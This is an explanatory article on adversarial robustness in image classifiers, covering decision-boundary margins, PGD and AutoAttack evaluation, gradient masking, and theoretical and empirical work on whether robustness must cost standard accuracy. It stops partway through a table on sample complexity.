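# Adversarial robustness, standard accuracy and the geometry of decision boundaries

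## Robust accuracy and distance to the decision boundary

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Ordinary image classifiers have very little of it. A change too small for a person to notice can make them misclassify a picture they had classified correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took this as a sign that the models had not learned the underlying concepts robustly. The best-tested remedy is to train on inputs altered in this way, but this usually lowers accuracy on unaltered ones. Whether that loss is avoidable depends largely on where a classifier's decision boundary lies and how close it is to the data.

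Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton collected in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. Krizhevsky lists 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, with exactly 1,000 test images from each class. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale from 0–255 to 0–1.

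### Scores, boundaries and margins

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. With two classes, a single score f(x) is enough. The classifier predicts one class when f(x) is positive and the other when it is negative, so the boundary is the set where f(x) = 0.

Distance is measured with a norm, a rule for the size of a change. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line length of the change, and the maximum norm is the largest change to any single number. The perturbation budget, written epsilon, is the largest change the adversary may make. A robustness figure is close to meaningless without its norm and budget. The usual choice for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 (about 0.031) in the maximum norm, which lets the adversary shift all 3,072 values at once, but none by more than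 8 of its 255 steps. A change that uses the whole allowance everywhere has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. The usual Euclidean budget on the same images is much smaller. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses 0.5 in its tests.

The margin of a correctly classified input is its distance, in the chosen norm, to the nearest point of the decision boundary. If the margin is larger than the perturbation budget, no allowed perturbation can change the model's prediction, and the input is a robust example for that model. Otherwise it is a non-robust example. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) uses "guarded" and "attackable" for much the same contrast. Decision boundaries can differ between models, so the same image can be robust for one model and non-robust for another.

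Nobody can write down the margin of a deep network as a formula, but for a linear classifier it takes a few lines. Let f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input value and b is a constant. The boundary is then flat (a hyperplane). Adding a change δ to the input moves the score by exactly w·δ. The largest value that w·δ can take when δ has size 1 is, by definition, the dual norm of w, so a change of size r moves the score by at most r times the dual norm. To reach the boundary the adversary has to move the score all the way to zero, a distance of |w·x + b|. The smallest change that manages it has size

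margin = |w·x + b| / (dual norm of w),

and a push in the direction that attains the maximum gets there with nothing wasted. When the adversary works in the maximum norm, the best push moves every value by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of its weight, which makes the dual norm the sum of the absolute weights. The Euclidean norm is its own dual.

Take w = (3, 4) and b = −3.5, so that an input has just two values and the boundary passes through (0.5, 0.5). In the maximum norm the dual norm of w is 3 + 4 = 7 (in the Euclidean norm it would be 5). With a budget of 8/255 the adversary can therefore take about 0.22 off any score. Here are three inputs whose true class is the positive one:

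| Input | Score | Distance to the boundary | Score after the worst allowed change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.60, 0.60) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.48 | correct, robust |
| B = (0.52, 0.52) | 0.14 | 0.02 | −0.08 | correct, non-robust |
| C = (0.49, 0.49) | −0.07 | 0.01, from the wrong side | −0.29 | misclassified |

The classifier gets A and B right, so its standard accuracy is 2/3 and its standard error is 1/3. Only A is still classified correctly under every allowed change, so the robust accuracy is 1/3 and the robust error is 2/3. The two errors differ because of B, which the classifier gets right but which an allowed change can move across the decision boundary. The share of such inputs is the boundary error, here 1/3. C is even closer to the boundary than B, but it doesn't count toward the boundary error because the classifier gets it wrong without any change.

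The same sum holds for any classifier and any data:

robust error = standard error + boundary error.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) state that a two-class classifier's robust error is the sum of its standard error and its boundary error, though the argument works for any number of classes. An input the classifier already gets wrong counts towards the robust error because the adversary can leave it unchanged. An input it gets right counts exactly when some allowed change brings it to the decision boundary or across, and the boundary error is the share of such inputs. No input belongs to both groups, so the two errors add up to the robust error. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed standard accuracy.

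The identity separates two kinds of robust failure, but it does not imply that reducing one term must increase the other. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) treats the boundary term as a margin correction added to the standard error. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) uses the same split to argue that fairness constraints can make a model easier to attack by bringing samples closer to its boundary.

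Finding true margins in a network takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use the logit margin instead. This is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, where a "logit" is a raw score before the network turns it into a probability. The logit margin can be a poor substitute for the true margin. Multiplying w and b in the example by 1,000 makes every score, and so every logit margin, 1,000 times larger, but the boundary does not move and A is still 0.1 away from it.

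### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training searches for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the scores for input x move away from its correct label y. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, puts the adversary inside the average:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

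The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, which finds the allowed change to an input that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that change. If the loss under the worst change were close to zero for every input, no allowed attack could fool the model.

Neither half has an exact solution for a deep network. The standard approximation to the inner half is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one update:

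new x = Π( x + α · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x) ).

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each input value to increase the loss. Using only its sign moves every value by the same step α, however steep the slope, which increases the loss fastest when the maximum norm limits the change. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget around the original input back to the edge of that budget.

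For input B the loss rises as the score falls, so the gradient points against w and both signs are −1. With α = 2/255, one step moves B from (0.52, 0.52) to roughly (0.512, 0.512) and lowers its score from 0.14 to 0.085. This is well within the budget, so the projection changes nothing. A second step lowers the score to 0.030, and a third lowers it to −0.025, across the boundary. The fourth step reaches the full budget of 8/255, and the projection undoes every step after that. On a linear classifier the gradient never changes direction, so PGD finds the exact worst case. On a network the direction can change, so PGD has to recompute the gradient after each step, and it may end at a local maximum of the loss that is not the global one.

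For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget and took seven steps of 2/255. The network then trains on the altered image with its original label. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, because the gradient at that maximum then gives a descent direction for the outer problem. Neither condition holds for a network trained with PGD, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily.

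Robust test accuracy can worsen while performance on the perturbed training data still improves, so the training loss is a poor guide to it. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, robust test error rose from 43.2% at its best to 51.4% by the end of training.

### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

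An input is robust only if no allowed change to it fools the model, and an attack tries only some of those changes. An attack that succeeds shows that the input is not robust, but one that fails may be too weak. Accuracy under a finite attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues measured one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at 56.1% under a single gradient step, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note that an attacker needs to find only one successful attack, while a defender must show that none exists.

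A mathematical proof occasionally supplies the missing lower bound. Croce and Hein list a model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between these two close figures. In 2020, methods with such guarantees could not compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. Most of the CIFAR-10 figures in the debate over accuracy therefore come from attacks.

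Robust accuracy measured with an attack can exceed the true value, by an amount that depends a good deal on the model. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This has held up fairly well for their own kind of model, whose reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 Croce and Hein lowered from 47.04% to 44.04%. It failed badly for many other defences, usually because of gradient masking.

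Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless or misleading to an attack, so the attack fails even though the decision boundary is near. Athalye and colleagues found several causes. A defence may include an operation with no usable derivative, add randomness that changes the gradient from run to run, or chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The team examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, all claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team's new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh in part.

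Scaling up a network's scores can make an attack fail without moving the decision boundary. When the scores are very large, the probability of the predicted class rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient of the usual training loss (cross-entropy) rounds to exactly 0, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues with a standard accuracy of 81.30%. Its apparent robust accuracy was 79.67% under an improved PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% under a set of four attacks. In a separate test, they divided the scores by a constant, which does not change the boundary or any prediction, and ordinary PGD began to work.

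Those four attacks make up AutoAttack, which has become the common test of robust accuracy. Two of them are versions of PGD that choose their own step size: they begin with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. One of the two uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that, for an input the model still gets right, equals

−(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

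The numerator is the logit margin, and the division cancels any rescaling of the logits, so large logits alone can no longer keep the attack from finding the decision boundary. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and so estimates the input's distance to the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients; it tries random changes and keeps those that help. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings are the same for every model, so the results don't depend on how well someone tuned the attacks for each one.

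AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one of 49 models without random components, and the drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Errors this large can reverse a conclusion about accuracy and robustness. One CIFAR-10 defence by Wang and Zhang had a standard accuracy of 92.82% and a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%. These figures would have beaten the Mądry model's (87.14% and 44.04%) on both counts, suggesting that the trade-off had been overcome. Under AutoAttack, the defence's robust accuracy was 26.93%, lower than the Mądry model's.

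Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, and it too gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists each model's AutoAttack accuracy next to the best known accuracy, which another attack may have pushed lower. There is also no reliable way to rule out gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs, including a gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one, but warned that the list might not cover every case. Others still treated passing this checklist as sufficient evidence that a defence did not rely on masking, until Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, produced a defence that passes it but owes its apparent robustness to masking. AutoAttack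 remains in use, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and applies it at a range of perturbation budgets.

### Robust and non-robust features

Researchers also use "robust" to describe properties of the data, called features. Whether an individual example is robust depends on the particular model, but a feature's robustness is defined by the data distribution and the set of allowed changes, without reference to a trained model.

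In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) formally define useful and robust features for two classes, with labels y = +1 or −1. A feature is any function f from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, such as a measure of how furry an image looks or of some faint, unnamed texture. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ, meaning the feature tends to agree with the label. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if the average is still at least γ after the adversary makes the allowed change to each input that minimizes y·f. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0, but its average after these changes is below 0.

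The margin calculation also applies to a linear feature. The adversary can lower y·f(x) on every input by the same amount, the budget times the dual norm of the weights. With weights (3, 4) and a budget of 8/255, this is again about 0.22. On data where such a feature has a usefulness of 0.6, it keeps 0.38 under attack and is robust. On data where its usefulness is only 0.2, the average drops to −0.02, so the feature is slightly correlated with the wrong class. Ordinary training does not favor features for being robust, since its loss rewards only usefulness.

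Under this definition, combining a robust, useful feature with a useless, fragile one can produce a feature that formally counts as useful and non-robust, even though the adversary does not break the useful part. Ilyas and colleagues concede this but argue that such features could not explain their experimental results, because classifiers trained on them would not have generalised to ordinary test images.

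## The case that robustness must cost accuracy

In some tasks, the features that make a classifier very accurate are ones that an allowed perturbation can reverse. No classifier can then be both very accurate and robust, whatever the training method or amount of data. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple task of this kind and proved that the conflict holds for every possible classifier.

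### One strong feature and many weak ones

The task has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals η·y plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where η is a small positive number. The adversary's perturbations are measured in the maximum norm.

A single weak feature is almost useless, but the noise largely cancels in the average of all d, which has mean η·y and standard deviation 1/√d. With η = 3/√d, the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only this average therefore does better than the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time when p = 0.95. But an adversary with a budget of 2η can subtract 2η·y from each weak feature, which moves the mean from η·y to −η·y. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the other class, and the averaging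 classifier is right 0.1% of the time.

The theorem extends this to all classifiers. If the budget is at least 2η, a classifier with standard accuracy 1 − e has a robust accuracy of at most

e · p / (1 − p).

The proof needs only two rates. Let u be how often the classifier contradicts both the strong feature and the weak ones when these point to the same class. Let v be how often it sides with the strong feature when they point to different classes. (Both rates are averages over the two classes.) On unaltered inputs the weak features always come from the true class. The classifier is then wrong if it contradicts both kinds of feature when the strong one is right, or sides with the strong one when that is wrong:

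standard error = p·u + (1 − p)·v.

Under the attack the weak features always come from the wrong class, so the same two habits now produce the right answers:

accuracy under attack = (1 − p)·u + p·v.

Multiplying the first line by p/(1 − p) gives p²u/(1 − p) + p·v. Since p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p. The product is therefore no smaller than the second line, which proves the bound.

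If p = 0.95 and e = 0.01, the strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, and a classifier with a 1% error can follow it on at most a fifth of those. When the strong feature is right, the attack makes the weak features point the other way, so the classifier cannot distinguish these inputs from the ones where the strong feature is wrong. It therefore follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time here too, and gets at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of attacked inputs right. The ceiling on accuracy under attack is 76% at a standard accuracy of 96%, and 95% at a standard accuracy of 95%, which a classifier reaches by using the strong feature alone.

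More data would not help, because even a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution faces the same bound. Tsipras and colleagues also analysed training a linear support vector machine on this task, with η at least 4/√d and p at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight, and both accuracies equal p. In this task, the best robust solution itself has lower standard accuracy, so the loss is not a defect of adversarial training.

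The result depends on p being clearly below 1. The bound restricts only classifiers that are more accurate than the strong feature, so if robust features alone gave 99.9% accuracy, relying on them would sacrifice almost no accuracy. The result also depends on the budget being at least 2η. To show how much this condition matters, the table gives the accuracy of three classifiers as the budget grows, with p = 0.95 and η = 3/√d. The classifier in the middle column follows the strong feature unless the weak average points the other way by more than η/2.

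| Budget | Weak average only | Strong feature with override | Strong feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 95% |
| η/2 | 93.3% | 97.4% | 95% |
| η | 50.0% | 89.0% | 95% |
| 3η/2 | 6.7% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 2η | 0.1% | 6.3% | 95% |

At a budget of η, half the minimum for the theorem to apply, the middle classifier has a standard accuracy of 99.7% and a robust accuracy of 89.0%. There is still a mild trade-off, because the adversary can now erase the weak features' signal completely and no classifier can exceed 95% under attack. At 2η, the same classifier's robust accuracy is 6.3%, equal to the theorem's upper bound for it. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends on the ratio of the budget to η. With 3,072 weak features, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has values, η would be about 0.054 and the theorem would apply at a budget of about 0.108, roughly a ninth of the noise in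 each feature.

Researchers still use the division into robust and non-robust features beyond this task, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) do in the theoretical analysis in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*.

### Narrow stripes and the TRADES loss

Robustness and accuracy can also conflict when the input fully determines the label. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the input is a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the classes alternate in stripes exactly as wide as the perturbation budget. With a budget of 0.1, there are ten stripes, negative from 0 to 0.1, positive from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on.

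A classifier that follows the stripes makes no standard errors, so it is the Bayes-optimal classifier, the one with the lowest possible standard error. But every input lies within 0.1 of a stripe's edge, so the adversary can always change the prediction, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that predicts "positive" everywhere has no decision boundary, so its robust error is the same as its standard error, 50%.

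No classifier can exceed that 50% robust accuracy. We can pair each input in a negative stripe with the positive input 0.1 to its right. The adversary can move either input to the midpoint, where the classifier gives only one answer, so the classifier fails on at least one input in every pair.

The conflict in this example depends on how wide the stripes are relative to the budget. If the stripes stay 0.1 wide and the budget is cut to 0.01, the stripe-following classifier still makes no standard errors, and its only non-robust inputs are those within 0.01 of one of the nine edges, 18% of the total. Pairing inputs 0.02 apart across each edge shows that no classifier has a lower robust error, so the most accurate classifier is now also the most robust. The same argument works whenever the stripes are at least four times as wide as the budget, so the conflict requires classes that alternate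 on about the scale of the perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues used the example to motivate a training method called TRADES. It minimises, over score functions f, the average of

φ(f(x)·y) + [ the maximum over allowed x′ of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ].

Here φ is a loss that is small for large positive values and grows for negative ones, such as the logistic loss log₂(1 + exp(−a)). The first term is the ordinary training loss, which rewards scores with the same sign as the label. The second doesn't use the label, and is small when x and every allowed x′ get scores of the same sign, well away from zero. It therefore pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Mądry's adversarial training doesn't separate accuracy and robustness into two terms.

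The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. As λ grows very large, the quantity inside the second φ shrinks to zero for every input, so the second term becomes a constant and only ordinary training is left. On the striped example, the solution then tends to the stripe-following classifier. As λ shrinks towards zero, even the slightest disagreement between f(x) and f(x′) incurs a very large penalty, and the solution tends to the constant classifier.

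For networks with many classes, the second term usually takes another form. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes it as β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predicted probabilities for the original input and for a perturbed input found with PGD. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. A larger β puts more emphasis on robustness, whereas a larger λ puts less.

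Zhang and colleagues justify the loss with a bound. The gap between a classifier's robust error and the lowest possible standard error is at most the sum of the loss's second term and a transformed version of its first. They also show that no tighter bound is possible without knowing the data distribution. These results do not prove that standard and robust error conflict on a given dataset. TRADES offers a way to choose between the two errors where they compete, which would be unnecessary on wide stripes because one classifier minimises both.

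### Exact results for Gaussian data

Both of these tasks were built to produce a conflict. The usual example without a deliberate conflict is a Gaussian mixture, in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points around its own mean. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) found the best possible robust classifier for two such clouds with the same spread in every direction and a Euclidean budget smaller than each mean's distance from the midpoint.

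The best robust classifier is linear, like the best ordinary one. Only an input's position along the line joining the two means matters, and the adversary can push every input along this line towards the other class by the full budget. Classifying under attack is therefore the same problem as ordinary classification with each mean moved towards the other by that amount. If the classes are equally common, the best boundary lies midway between the means in both problems, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust and there is no trade-off. Its error is still higher under attack than on unperturbed inputs.

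If one class is rarer, the best boundary lies nearer to the rare class's mean, and it has to shift further when the means move together. Dobriban and colleagues plot an example with means at −1 and +1, a spread of 1, a positive class that makes up 20% of the data, and a budget of 0.5. Their formula puts the most accurate boundary at 0.69 and the most robust one at 1.39. Moving from the first to the second raises the standard error from 11.2% to 13.7% and lowers the robust error from 20.8% to 18.6%. The conflict is real and no training method can remove it, but it amounts to a couple of percentage points on each side. (The most accurate classifier does slightly worse under attack than one that always answers "negative", which is wrong 20% of the time.)

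A third class can make the effect much larger. When a class lies between two others, the best robust classifier of this kind gives it either a region at least twice as wide as the adversary's budget or no region at all, since an adversary can push any input out of a narrower one. In one example, the middle class makes up 30% of the data, and a classifier that never predicts it is more robust than the Bayes-optimal one. A small change in the class proportions can switch the best robust classifier abruptly from one arrangement to the other.

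The choice of norm also matters. Against a maximum-norm adversary, the best linear classifier for two classes comes from soft-thresholding the means. Each feature's weight is its mean shrunk toward zero by the budget, or zero if the mean is no larger than the budget. With feature means of 1 and 0.05 and a budget of 0.1, the weights go from 1 and 0.05 to 0.9 and 0. The second feature predicts the label slightly, so ignoring it lowers accuracy even when the classes are equally common. This is the same mechanism as in the Tsipras model, but in data with a more ordinary distribution.

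All of these results concern the best classifier possible. Models trained on a limited sample behave less tidily. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, calculated the accuracy of adversarially trained linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes when the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of features. The effect on standard accuracy depends on the norm and on whether some linear classifier can separate the training examples with room to spare for the attack:

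| | Training data robustly separable | Not separable |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean budget | no effect | improves |
| Maximum-norm budget | falls | improves at first, then falls as the budget grows |

The "no effect" entry arises because a Euclidean budget reduces every training margin by the same amount, so the linear classifier with the widest margin stays the same. The improvements show that adversarial training can also regularize a model that has too little data. Tsipras and colleagues saw this on MNIST, where adversarial training raised standard accuracy when there were few training images, but the benefit disappeared as they added more.

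### Directions that cost nothing to defend

If robust models lose accuracy because they stop using predictive features, then dropping features that predict nothing should not reduce accuracy. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2025), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, confirmed this in a model where the adversary can be stronger in some directions than in others. The inputs are Gaussian, and the label depends, apart from some noise, on a single direction in the input space, which they call the teacher. A linear classifier must learn this direction from examples.

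When the attack concentrates on directions at right angles to the teacher, sufficiently strong adversarial training reduces the boundary error to zero, so the robust error equals the standard error. A classifier trained on a limited sample gives these directions some weight by accident. An adversary can exploit that weight, and removing it discards nothing that helps predict the label. When the attack is aligned with the teacher, the boundary error and the standard error trade off against each other. The robust error is then lowest at one particular strength of adversarial training, which has to be found by trying several.

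Tanner and colleagues also found that the trade-off requires more than one kind of feature. If all features are equally useful and equally exposed, the effect of adversarial training on both errors vanishes in the limit of large data. With one robust and one non-robust block of features, moving protection towards the non-robust block lowers the boundary error and raises the standard error. If the budget is small enough, the boundary error falls by more than the standard error rises, so the robust error falls. They report similar behaviour on CIFAR-10.

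This is consistent with the result of Tsipras and colleagues, because their weak features all carry some information about the label. But it shows that the general claim that robustness reduces accuracy is too broad. The loss of accuracy depends on how much of the attack falls on directions that help predict the label.

### The theorem on linear transformers

The most recent result of this kind applies to models that learn a task from their input. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026), Kumano studied a simplified version of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. The model receives labelled examples followed by an unlabelled query, which it must classify without changing its parameters. The adversary perturbs only the query.

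The theorem assumes that each task consists of two equally likely Gaussian classes, and that all tasks share the same mean and covariance (the pattern of spreads and correlations among the features) up to a random rotation. The Euclidean budget must be smaller than the length of the mean. The loss must be smooth, decreasing and strictly convex, with bounded derivatives; the logistic loss qualifies. The model must have at least r layers, where r is the number of distinct levels of spread among the directions in which the mean has a component.

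Under these conditions, adversarial training across many tasks brings the robust error on a new task arbitrarily close to the lowest any classifier could achieve, as the number of training tasks and the number of examples per task both grow. Ordinary training leaves a fixed gap whenever the budget is above zero and r is at least 2, even with unlimited tasks and examples. If r is 1, ordinary training already gives the most robust classifier, which agrees with Dobriban and colleagues' result for equally common classes with equal spread. Kumano also proves that adversarial training can lower standard accuracy when tasks and examples are unlimited.

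The formulas for the two best classifiers show the source of the conflict. For mean μ and covariance Σ, the most accurate linear weights are Σ⁻¹μ, and the most robust ones are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with the budget. Kumano credits earlier work for closely related formulas. The first formula divides each feature's mean by its variance, so a feature with a tiny mean gets a large weight if its variance is also very small. Adding τ to every variance removes most of that advantage.

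Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. The most accurate weights are in the ratio 1 to 20 and give a standard accuracy of 98.7%. With a Euclidean budget of about 0.203, τ is 0.1 and the most robust weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. Switching to these weights raises robust accuracy from 66.1% to 82.3% but lowers standard accuracy by about seven percentage points, to 91.5%, even though the classes are equally common and the distribution is fully known.

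Like the other results, the theorem is about Gaussian data. Kumano notes that it does not cover tasks whose means or covariances differ, and that nobody has yet tested robust pretraining at the scale of modern foundation models.

### How far natural images resemble these models

Tsipras and colleagues looked for their mechanism in real images, starting with linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens in MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while the adversarially trained one gave them none. They also made a robust classifier without adversarial training, by restricting an ordinary one to the pixels most closely related to the label. As they allowed it more pixels, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates outside the invented task, although a linear classifier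 for two digits is much simpler than a deep network for photographs.

Their deep networks, from 2018, lost more standard accuracy as the budget grew. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy fell from 92.2% without adversarial training to 89.6% with a maximum-norm budget of 2/255, 86.5% with 4/255 and 79.6% with 8/255. On MNIST, it was 99.3% without adversarial training and 99.4% with a budget of 0.1, and fell to 97.4% only at the largest budget, 0.3. To test whether the losses arose simply because the networks never saw unaltered images in training, the team trained on an equal mix of altered and unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised standard accuracy by about five points and lowered robust accuracy by about four.

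Kumano's 2026 experiments used six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on two-class tasks made from image collections. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy went from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%.

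These losses are what the theorems predict, but they are weak evidence that the theorems apply, because limited data or an imperfect training method could produce the same pattern in a task that has an accurate and robust solution. Applying the argument to images would require showing that robust features leave a sizeable share of images undecided and that the remaining useful features are weak compared with the perturbation budget. The striped example needs classes that nearly touch, so it would not apply to well-separated image classes. Gaussian classes overlap, so even the best classifier makes mistakes on them, and Dobriban and colleagues note that cutting off the tails to separate the classes would lead to a large test error.

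Human vision is the obvious counterexample, since people recognise a picture just as well after a change they cannot see. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, today's models may still get part of their accuracy from such features and lose it when robust training removes them. They defend the claim that the task itself forces a loss with their first answer but give it up with their second, because a better method might avoid a loss that comes from the models and how they learn.

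## The case that the loss of accuracy can be avoided

A better training method can avoid the loss of accuracy only if some classifier is both accurate and robust on the same data. Such a classifier always exists when inputs with different labels lie far enough apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured these distances in four image datasets and concluded that the loss comes from current training methods rather than the task itself.

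### Classes with a gap between them

Yang and colleagues call a set of classes r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. An adversary with a budget below r then cannot move two differently labelled inputs to the same point, which is how it defeats every classifier on the narrow stripes. The table gives the smallest maximum-norm distance they found between differently labelled images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains larger photographs of animals.

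| Images | Closest pair, both in the training set | Closest pair, one test and one training image | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget. Any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 54 of the 255 steps in some colour value, and perturbing both images within the budget could reduce that difference by only 16 steps. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images: two copies of one image with conflicting labels, and one very noisy image.

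For separated classes, Yang and colleagues could write down a robust classifier. For each class i it computes

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible input of class i) / r,

and it predicts the class with the smallest value. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the prediction stays correct. On CIFAR-10, an image altered by 8/255 would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from the rest. The function is also locally smooth (Lipschitz, in the technical term), because moving the input by some amount changes each f_i by at most that amount divided by r.

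This does not contradict the bound Tsipras and colleagues proved, because the tails of their Gaussian features overlap and leave no gap between the classes.

The measurements cover only samples of images, whereas the construction requires the classes to be separated across all possible images. Yang and colleagues concede this, and suggest that close pairs with different labels are too rare to turn up in the test sets. A gap is also a weak condition in 3,072 dimensions. Suppose 50,000 images were filled with random values and labelled by coin toss. The chance that a given pair would be within 0.212 of each other in all 3,072 values is about 1 in 10^1294, so these classes would pass the same test even though there is nothing to learn. The classifier above works because it uses the true location of each class. If it has only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour rule. The table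 then guarantees that a CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 from every training image with the wrong label, but not that one with the right label is any closer.

Yang and colleagues' experiments also suggested that the loss of accuracy was a problem of learning. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of unaltered training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the figures were about 93% and 43.5%. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised one TRADES model's robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and its standard accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. Ordinary training reached a standard accuracy of 93.8%, so most of the loss remained.

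### How many examples a robust classifier needs

Human vision suggests that a network could learn to be both accurate and robust. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) calls this inference tempting but answers it with a "No Free Robustness" theorem about a family of data distributions. For each distribution, a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists, and one learning algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% standard accuracy.

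Ordinary learning is easy in this family because the sign of the last coordinate always gives the label. If the adversary can flip that sign, a robust classifier has to use the other coordinates, which are binary and may determine the label by any rule. Twenty such coordinates have about a million combinations. A training set of 50,000 random examples covers fewer than 5% of these, and the learner can only guess the labels of the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, its robust accuracy would be about 52%.

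Few real tasks follow an arbitrary rule. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a gap also exists for two ordinary Gaussian classes. Suppose each of 3,072 features has a mean of +1 or −1 in the positive class and the opposite mean in the negative class, with noise of standard deviation 4.5. A simple learner flips the signs of the negative examples, averages all the examples, and uses the result as its weights. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.5, its typical accuracies are:

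| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 1% |
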